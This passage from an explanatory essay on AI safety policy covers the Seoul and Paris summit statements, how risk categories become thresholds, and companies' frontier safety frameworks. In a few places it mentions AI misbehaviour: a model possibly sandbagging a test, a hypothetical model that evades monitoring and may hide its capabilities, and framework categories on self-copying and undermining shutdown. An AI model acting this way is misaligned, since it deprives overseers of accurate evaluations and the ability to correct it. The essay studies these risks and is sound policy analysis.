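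"Intention" in this test therefore means what a reader can find in the document and its setting, so a minister's private reservations do not count. This is one reason diplomats choose verbs carefully. Britain's official guidance on treaties, for example, advises officials to use "shall" in a treaty and "will" in a text meant to have only political force.

### From "recognize" to "commit"

The ministers used weak verbs in the AI Seoul Summit statement. They "recognize" their role in establishing frameworks for managing risk, "acknowledge" their role in identifying thresholds and "plan to" share best practices. None of these is by itself a promise to act, so a government that recognises its role and then does nothing has not broken its word. MLex reported in its headline that nations "commit" to defining thresholds, but the ministers had only planned to define them.

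In the later parts of the statement, the ministers said they were "committed" to supporting innovation, promoting AI education and advancing AI technologies. They did not use this stronger word in the six paragraphs on safety.

In November 2026 the signatories used the word "commit" repeatedly, including about safety. After *Qatar v. Bahrain*, that cannot simply be dismissed as political language, because the Court relied on the fact that the ministers had listed commitments. But the Court also considered what those commitments were. The Doha minutes settled a procedure between named parties and gave a date from which the next step could be taken. In Paris the signatories committed to "establishing a structured framework for cooperation", but they have yet to decide what will be in it. Many of the more specific promises leave room not to act. Developers will support independent evaluation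 "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The circumstances also suggest that the governments did not intend to bind one another. Nine companies signed the same text as the nine governments, and a treaty under the Vienna Convention is an agreement between states. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* case of 1952, the International Court refused to treat a contract between Iran and a foreign oil company as a treaty. The companies' signatures would not by themselves prevent the governments from binding one another, but they make it less likely that the governments intended to. The text also has no clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or dispute settlement. The Dutch government filed it as a "diplomatic statement", while the Élysée published it as a press release.

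The list of signatories is uncertain. Stanciuc named six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list has nine countries and nine companies, not including Sakana. For a treaty with many parties, a depositary, usually a government or the UN secretary-general, keeps the official record of who has joined, but nobody seems to do that here.

A court would most likely also find no legal obligation in the sentence where the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format. The signatories set no deadline, the standard format does not yet exist, and each of them can decide which findings are sensitive. Still, a lawyer looking for a binding duty in the declaration would probably start with this sentence, because treaty drafters use the word "agree" and publication is a definite act.

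A signatory that ignores the declaration therefore commits no international wrong and owes no one compensation. The other signatories can still complain, quote its promise back to it or exclude it from the next meeting. These responses put less political pressure on a signatory whose promise was vague, just as vague wording weakens a legal duty.

### What became of the Seoul deadline

In paragraph W3, the Seoul ministers said they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the model capabilities that could cause it, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, which was less than nine months away.

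There is no public record of the signatory governments making any such proposals. The work that took place was mostly research. Over the summer of 2024, the OECD held a consultation open to anyone interested, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which included questions as basic as what should be required of a system that exceeds a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far experts surveyed that September and October agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

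The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one. They also expected companies to disclose any crossing. They were divided on how to set a given threshold, how many tiers there should be and what role the amount of training computation should play. Schuett and colleagues ran the survey because it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate", and they ended by asking for more research. They also warned that they had never directly asked whether thresholds suited the problem, so the survey may have overstated how desirable participants found thresholds. The full results appeared in August 2025, six months after the summit.

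The researchers did present early findings in time. At a meeting of OECD experts in November 2024, some participants pointed to a large gap between what people can measure and what they would like to measure, according to the OECD's summary (2025). Others distinguished how much risk a model poses, which researchers can investigate at least in principle, from how much risk is tolerable, which is a value judgement. If that is right, no survey of experts could have completed the task in W3, because part of it was a decision that only the ministers could make.

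Three days before the Paris summit, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on thresholds. The announcement, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cited the Seoul ambition, but the session was a discussion among specialists, with one panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?". According to the OECD summary, participants said thresholds are harder to set for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because frontier systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when discussion of its thresholds began. The organisers' list of open questions still included what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

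Governments could have started with rougher thresholds. *AI risk thresholds*, published before the summit by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), suggested interim ones based on whether a model can help to synthesise biological agents, copy itself or improve its own code, together with a limit on training computation. Experts could then turn these into numbers where possible. CFG pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce. The idea of interim thresholds does not appear in the Paris statement.

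Observers mostly blamed politics. Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* had warned that a broader agenda could dilute the focus on safety. Afterwards, Transformer wrote that Paris was supposed to build on the promises from Seoul but "ignored them entirely", and accused President Macron of turning the event into a showcase for French technology companies. The article also said that Anne Bouverot, the summit's chief organiser, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the programme had no place for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul to publish.

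Both explanations are probably right, but about different failures. The technical difficulties explain why nobody produced a figure. The host's control of the draft seems the likelier reason the Paris statement omitted thresholds, since participants could still have reported what the OECD had learned and set a new date. Britain and South Korea had chaired the summit that produced W3. France, which chaired the next one, had signed the Seoul statement but wanted a different kind of summit. It left thresholds off the agenda, and no government had an official duty to put them on it.

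### Why states choose soft law

In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal gave an influential account of why governments use such weak instruments. They compared agreements by how strongly each obliges the parties, how precise it is and how much power it delegates to an outside body, such as a court. Hard law is strong on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of them. The Seoul statement is so weak on all three that Abbott and Snidal might have classed it as a purely political arrangement rather than soft law, but their reasons why governments choose softer agreements still apply.

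Soft agreements are quick and easy to make. Negotiators argue less over wording that no court will enforce, and parliaments usually do not have to ratify the result. The Paris Declaration followed the September Call by seven weeks, while a treaty with many parties usually takes years. Governments also give up less control over their own affairs, so they can sign with rivals more easily.

Uncertainty is perhaps the best reason to choose a non-binding text for AI. States that do not yet understand a problem may not want to bind themselves to a solution, because it could burden them in ways they did not foresee. With a non-binding text, they can try an approach and revise it after seeing the results. The Bletchley participants thought that the AI systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control. If they had written a treaty based on that belief, they would have needed to amend it within three years,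 when leaders were describing systems that had broken into real computers.

One objection to soft law is that it lets governments get publicity for announcing red lines, and nobody can hold them to account if nothing follows. W3 is good evidence for this view, since the deadline passed with almost no consequences for any of the 27 countries. A Transformer writer concluded that the age of "polite summit declarations" had to end.

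Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported that Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded the point when NRK asked him what a call like the one in September changes. But he said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries do the leading research. Abbott and Snidal would give much the same reply. A small country without a frontier developer may well have to choose between a weak text and none. Binding agreements can also change little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with many treaties mainly because those treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway.

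This is a reasonable defence of writing soft law, but not of writing it as loosely as in W3. Even in a text with no legal force, the ministers could have named an institute to draft proposals, asked it to report by January and put its report on the agenda in France. They would have given up very little sovereignty by doing so. The lapse would also have been easier to see, which may be why some governments preferred an "ambition".

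### A promise to follow national standards

The November signatories connected their promises to law more directly. They committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that are "established or recognized by competent national authorities", throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. The practical effect of this commitment depends almost entirely on what those authorities do. If they have made a safety standard compulsory, a company must follow it with or without the declaration. If they have not set or recognised one, the company has nothing to comply with under this commitment.

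"Recognized" could prove the more useful verb, because an authority might recognise a standard written by an industry body or another country without waiting for its own parliament to pass a law. The companies that signed would then have publicly promised to follow that standard, even where the law did not require it, and to follow it during training, before any customer had used the model.

It is less clear which authorities count. The signatories did not limit the phrase to countries that signed, so an American regulator could presumably set the standards for OpenAI and Anthropic even though the American government did not sign. A Dutch or Japanese authority might claim the same role for these companies' models once people in its country use them. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose AI are enforced by the Commission's AI Office, which is not a national authority. The drafters surely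 did not mean to exclude it, but a lawyer applying the sentence would want it rewritten.

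## How a risk category becomes a threshold

Before a national authority can hold a company to a safety standard, someone has to turn a phrase such as "assist with biological weapons" into a rule that a tester can apply. This takes five decisions. Someone must describe a scenario in which a person uses the model to cause harm, identify the capabilities the model would need to help, choose a test for them, decide which results are unacceptable, and say what the developer must do after such a result. The Seoul ministers made part of the first decision when they limited their category to non-state actors, but they left everything else undecided.

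### Five steps from phrase to rule

A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a means of attack. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novices with some basic science, people trained to about master's level, expert teams and state programmes. The choice of attacker largely determines which models will cross the threshold. Companies mostly make this choice today, and they cannot cover every scenario. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) advises starting with a few key scenarios, because listing every path to harm is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology. Any path left off the list then counts as zero risk. A time limit can also exclude risks. Counting only harm that occurs within twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would leave out a weapon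 that takes several years to develop.

The next decision is what the model would have to contribute. Risk modellers usually break an attack into stages that must all succeed, then multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 20% chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge and then a 1% chance of managing the practical work, which gives a 0.2% chance of doing both. A model that taught the attacker perfectly could raise the first figure to 100%, but the attacker would still succeed only 1% of the time.

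A test of knowledge alone can exaggerate the danger when practical work is the main obstacle. According to Anterola and colleagues, most existing biological tests concentrate on knowledge, while the later stages, which have the gravest potential consequences, lack agreed tests. They also warn against relying on the practical obstacles for long, because laboratory automation is reducing them. An attacker who can choose between several routes at one stage is more likely to get through than simply multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage would suggest. Biosecurity specialists have to make these judgments, but few of them also know what current AI models can do.

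Evaluators can test a model for a capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that is quick and cheap to run. Red-teaming by experts costs more but is more accurate. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, which is the comparison needed to apply the Seoul word "meaningfully". In one such study, published by RAND in 2024, teams using the language models of the time produced attack plans that were not measurably more viable than those of teams with only the internet.

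Developers often run private tests, so outsiders struggle to check the results. The samples can also be too small to support firm conclusions. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and help from a later model, Opus 4.5, by 1.97, just below the factor of two that the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the whole series could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and underperformed.

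*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes separating the value judgment about how much risk is acceptable from the measurement of that risk. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure, and a statistical test would then show whether a system stays below it. Levy and Perl found no numerical level of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the main American risk management framework or the Council of Europe's AI convention. Their test covers a system's internal errors, not deliberate misuse, so it cannot measure how much a system helps someone with a weapon. The same separation of judgment and measurement could work for that risk, too.

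Whoever sets the level should also say how sure the tester has to be. If a model succeeds in two trials out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If the limit is 30%, the model would pass if the tester used the observed rate of 20%, but fail if the tester used the upper end of that range.

Finally, somebody has to decide the consequence of crossing the threshold, which need not be a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, run further tests, add safeguards or stop, with stricter responses at higher levels of risk. The right response depends partly on how the company releases the model. A model safe enough to use inside the company may be too dangerous to offer to the public, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.

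### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple way to estimate the yearly harm from misuse is to multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm done by a success. To estimate how much of this harm an AI model adds, a modeller calculates the harm with and without the AI model and takes the difference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller version of this comparison, which Anterola and colleagues build on.

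All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without the model each has a 0.1% chance of success, and with it 0.3%. A successful attack kills 500 people. The model has added 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002, to each group's chance, so the extra harm is:

40 × 0.002 × 500 = 40 expected deaths a year

"Expected" here means averaged over many years. The attackers would succeed about once in eight years with the model and once in 25 years without it, so in most years nobody would die. A regulator may well judge a rare disaster differently from 40 separate deaths every year, and many safety regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

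If an authority accepted at most one extra expected death a year, the company's safeguards would have to cut the figure from 40 to one, removing 97.5% of the added risk. That would be difficult, because determined users can often get around such safeguards.

With 4 attempts a year instead of 40, the same model adds only 4 expected deaths, and the safeguards need to remove 75% of the added risk. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows well. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which proposes a score for the danger of AI help with biological weapons, uses the number of mass murders in 2017 (30) as its rate of occurrence. Very few mass murderers have tried to use biological weapons, so this figure is little more than a placeholder.

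Companies know more about their models, but governments may know more about would-be attackers. A company that estimates the risk alone can also choose a convenient number, and Koessler and colleagues worry that a strict limit gives companies a reason to choose a low one. They suggest that outsiders check the estimates or that separate assessors estimate separate stages of an attack. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total towards a desired result.

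The baseline for comparison is also open to dispute. Suppose each new model raises the chance of success by only 0.005 percentage points over the previous one. Each then adds exactly one expected death a year and meets the limit. After 40 such releases, the chance of success has risen from 0.1% to 0.3% and the expected toll is 40 deaths a year higher, although no company ever broke the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Developers currently use various baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' products. An authority could prevent the slow rise by fixing one baseline for everybody, such as the world before these models existed, though that world gets harder to measure over time.

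Anterola and colleagues tried the calculation for cyberattacks, using partly real data. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). On their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. Keeping the increase below $1 billion would require cutting dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also left out AI's help to defenders, which could be considerable.

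Partly for this reason, their proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk depends on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figure. They report that no model released before 2026 did so. In tests of ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded twice and Mythos Preview six times. Under the proposal, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero. The rule also fixes how much text the model may process and produce during the test, because models do better when they are allowed more. Otherwise, a company could pass by allowing its model too little text to complete the attack.

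### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The limit of one expected death is a risk threshold because it concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. The simulated network attack is a capability threshold. Legislators have so far relied mainly on compute thresholds, which count the operations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues argue that the three kinds of threshold suit different purposes and cannot replace one another.

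| Threshold | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Developers can measure it easily and predict it before training | Very loosely related to harm | A first filter for models that need closer attention |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | More closely related to harm, and easier to assess than risk | Leaves out attackers' numbers and society's defences | The main trigger for safeguards |
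| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Concerns the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable | A guide to where capability thresholds should lie |

The paper recommends that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to find the capabilities at which a model would exceed it. Those capabilities become the working threshold. In the invented example, the limit of one death would come first. Analysts would then estimate how much help a model can give before it adds more than one death, and testers would check whether a model can give that much help. For now, the paper says, risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them.

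Stating a risk threshold is useful mainly because a company that has named its limit in advance cannot easily decide, after a worrying result, that the risk was acceptable all along. A regulator can also use expected deaths to compare dangers as different as a cyberattack on a hospital and an epidemic, whereas two capability thresholds might allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. And a risk threshold leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

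Other industries already set limits on the probability of harm. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But there is no agreed level across industries and countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite accepted likelihoods from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. An AI regulator copying an existing limit could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

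Most research since 2024 supports this account of capability thresholds, including its reservations. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds mainly show that harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is. This makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard is excessive or too weak. They also think capability thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, especially violations of fundamental rights, which may not show up in a model's performance.

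For AI research done by AI, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't require estimating harm. A model crosses it if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Anyone with the right benchmark data could check this, but it seems they would have to wait three months to do so.

Compute thresholds have attracted stronger criticism. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that any fixed figure becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The European Commission can update the EU's figure without going back to the full Parliament, which helps if it acts in time.

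A developer can also get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones or letting the model compute for longer when it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The existing regimes it surveys count training computation, and none imposes a duty based on the computation a model does in use.

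Regulators also have to take companies' figures largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical way to verify that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed all its training runs. Proposed thresholds also differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. In the proposals for international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, the amount of training compute above which a model would be prohibited ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

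Compute thresholds could still serve as a first filter, which is all that Koessler and colleagues wanted them to be. But if the law requires scrutiny only of models above the threshold, a dangerous model below it may never get the capability tests that would reveal the danger.

### A proposed threshold for every category

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the most complete attempt to write thresholds for a whole list of risks. It starts from the promise companies made in Seoul to define "intolerable" risk, and draws on a review of companies' policies, government texts and practice in other industries. The first draft covered only capabilities that malicious people might exploit. After a roundtable and a workshop in late 2024, the team added harms such as discrimination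 and job losses, arguing that widely used systems can do serious damage gradually.

They compare a model with a suitable base case, usually what people could do with existing sources, and look for a "substantial" increase in risk. They define substantial as more than merely detectable, so that a developer is not punished for running tests sensitive enough to pick up small effects. They set the threshold at roughly this point to leave a margin of safety before the harm becomes severe. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest staying well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, because users can often get around them. The Seoul ministers had a similar idea when they wrote of capabilities "without appropriate mitigations".

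| Risk category | A model crosses the recommended threshold if it... |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature or manuals for malicious use |
| Cyber operations | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
| Model autonomy | can copy itself or leave its developer's control, do research tasks critical to improving AI models, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help develop autonomous lethal weapons |
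| Persuasion and manipulation | makes fraud or the theft of sensitive information more effective than existing techniques, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity | produces illegal content on request, or has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
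| Discrimination | exceeds industry standards for bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace many workers without adequate protection, leaving large groups unable to support themselves |

These recommendations are more specific than the international statements, but most of them still lack a number. Raman and colleagues give model sentences with "x%" and "y%" where the figures would go, and intend others to fill them in. The recommendation on discrimination comes closest to having a number. They say that a ratio of outcomes between demographic groups of 0.8 to 1.2 usually indicates little disparity, though it can hide worse treatment of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Discrimination is probably easier to quantify because statistics on loans and job applications are plentiful, unlike statistics on AI-assisted biological attacks.

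Several of the thresholds also concern events that no test before release could measure. Whether displaced workers fall into poverty depends on the state's welfare policy as much as on the model, and whether attackers outpace defenders depends on what the defenders do. A regulator could use such thresholds to decide when to step in after release, but they would be of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

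The recommended threshold for autonomy lacks the margin of safety. The text says that this threshold should come several levels before a model can replicate itself, but the recommendation names the ability to replicate. A developer that followed it literally would react only once the model had reached the red line.

Raman and colleagues want governments, rather than companies alone, to decide how much harm is acceptable, and want developers to prove that their models stay below that limit. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crosses one.

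### What risk models still cannot estimate

Filling in the missing numbers requires risk models that nobody yet knows how to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the obstacles. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Waiting for one to provide the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent it.

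The baseline is also becoming harder to establish. To measure what AI adds to an attack, modellers need to know how attackers fare without it, but as criminals come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer unaided attacks to compare with. It is also seldom clear from incident records whether the attackers used AI. Researchers may then have to rely on uplift studies with recruited volunteers, who are unlikely to behave much like real attackers.

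Modellers usually assume that the stages of an attack are independent, though they seldom are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each of two stages. The chance of passing both is 1% if the stages are independent, but 10% if anyone who can pass one can always pass the other. An AI model that is good at one stage is likely to be good at others, so assuming independence can make the estimated risk much too low. Correcting this is laborious because a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

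Participants also doubted that any set of scenarios covers enough of the possible attacks. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, whereas an authority setting a safety limit would want an upper bound. More detailed models would not necessarily help, because without good data the extra detail can make a guess look precise.

Some developers and researchers try to get round these problems with benchmarks or with simulated experts, which are language models asked to estimate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as evidence of a capability, not as a measure of risk. Simulated experts are cheap and sometimes agree with human ones, but it is somewhat circular to ask AI models how dangerous AI models are.

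The gaps are wider in biology than in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues decided they could not yet defend a numerical threshold for biological risk. They found no biological test that is hard enough to separate current models, accepted by several organisations and complete enough to cover a whole attack. They could say only that a threshold should eventually measure mainly how far a model helps with the practical stages of an attack.

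Risk models may be more useful for ranking safeguards than for setting limits. Two models can give very different estimates of the number of deaths and still both show that restricting access would prevent more of them than filtering answers. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour using several models side by side. Some participants thought that developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. The paper adds that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

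### The example model

A single invented case makes it easier to compare the laws that have adopted these categories. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue has trained a frontier AI model, called the example model from here on, with 3 × 10^25 operations. The company's tests find that the model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, is strong at finding software flaws and occasionally evades monitoring.

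The model's training compute is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of the one in the revoked American order, so even this first filter gives different results under the two rules. The company's revenue matters wherever a law applies only to large developers, though it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

The model's help with a biological weapon fits the Seoul ministers' description of a severe risk. It may not meet the Berkeley threshold, because the testers found the help meaningful but did not say it was substantially greater than what a novice could get from existing sources. The result is also not enough to estimate expected deaths, which would require knowing the novice's chance of success with and without the model, the number of people likely to try, and the harm they would do.

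Skill at finding software flaws is also ambiguous evidence of risk. Anterola and colleagues treat finding flaws and carrying out a complete break-in as separate capabilities, and the company has evidence only of the first. The same skill could also have the defensive uses that the White House companies mentioned.

Occasional evasion of monitoring counts as a severe risk under the Seoul wording, which covers a propensity to evade human oversight. It might not count as deception under the Berkeley proposal, which applies only if a model deceives its evaluators "substantially and persistently". The evasion also casts doubt on the company's other results, because the model might also hide what it can do during a test. It may be able to give the novice more help than it did.

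## What companies wrote under the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, promising safety frameworks "focused on severe risks". The text doesn't list any severe risks, and the ministers didn't describe the risks they considered severe until the next day. Each company therefore had to choose which dangers to cover as well as how much danger was too much.

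### The wording of the promise

Paragraph II of the text, which the UK government announced with South Korea, required companies to explain how they had chosen their thresholds for "intolerable" risk and to give examples of situations that would pose such a risk. A company could base a threshold on an estimate of risk or on a model's capabilities, safeguards or use, as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed it.

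Paragraph IV contains the strictest promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the threshold. Governments and other "trusted actors" advise on the thresholds, but companies do not need their approval.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds, tests its models against them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies with equally dangerous models can therefore both keep the commitments, even if only one releases its model. Companies also have a reason to set vague thresholds, because a company with cautious thresholds is more likely to break the commitments than one with high or vague ones.

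The companies also noted that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided they publish their reasons. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

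### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By then Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China had also signed. The count closest to the deadline is from March 2025, when METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had published a framework (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

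METR's count of companies with published frameworks was still twelve in December 2025. In June 2026, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues reported in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish one. They relied on METR's records, so they may have missed a framework published shortly before their report.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung published less than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

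The eight include all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere. When Inflection signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months earlier, so Inflection may no longer have been trying to build frontier models. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of the eight could say they have none. That would be a reason to keep their frameworks very short, but they had still promised to publish them.

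Even the published frameworks often omit commitments the companies had made. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Nine companies stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) did both. So fewer than a third of the signatories had put both parts of paragraph IV into a published framework. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause development.

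METR recorded which elements each framework contains but did not grade the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or said precisely which capabilities would make them pause development. This is compatible with METR's count, because a company can promise to halt without saying exactly when.

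In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the American commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These low scores are hard to interpret because companies may do more about security than they are willing to describe in public.

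### How the companies' categories compare with the governments'

The table compares four frameworks. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other three come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | Main risks covered | Threshold for help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
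| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
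| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | "High": the model meaningfully helps someone with a scientific education to build a known weapon. "Critical": it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person |

All four companies cover chemical and biological weapons and are concerned about people who lack the expertise to build them unaided. This concern is close to the first severe risk the Seoul ministers listed. Cyberattacks, which the ministers omitted, are among the most common risks in company frameworks.

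The companies agree much less about loss of control. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that Google DeepMind now addresses models that might interfere with their operators' ability "to direct, modify or shut down" their operations. This closely matches what governments mean by loss of control. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several of the relevant abilities as "research categories", including a model copying itself, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests, along with nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI studies these categories, but they do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It therefore has no threshold specifically for the ministers' second severe risk, the evasion of human oversight.

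Companies have gone further than governments on AI that does AI research. Six of the twelve frameworks cover it, while the closest any international text comes is the G7's phrase "training other models". Anthropic says it covers this risk because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Its threshold is met if a model could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation could plausibly explain the increase. Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold for the same risk that requires progress to be five times faster than trend, so Anthropic's would probably be reached much sooner.

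Most companies leave out the societal harms that appeared in the White House and G7 lists. The exceptions are Cohere and Nvidia, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale. Companies also differ on whether their frameworks should cover manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later.

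The example model would get a different result from each framework. It gives a novice "meaningful" help, so it would reach OpenAI's High threshold if that help is also meaningful compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic requires significant help, which may mean more than meaningful help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which the developer does not have the figures to estimate. Microsoft's depends on whether the model "significantly" lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Reaching any of these thresholds would not automatically stop the model's release, because the company could add safeguards first.

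OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 also avoids the "boiling frog" problem, because the company compares every new model with the same tools.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

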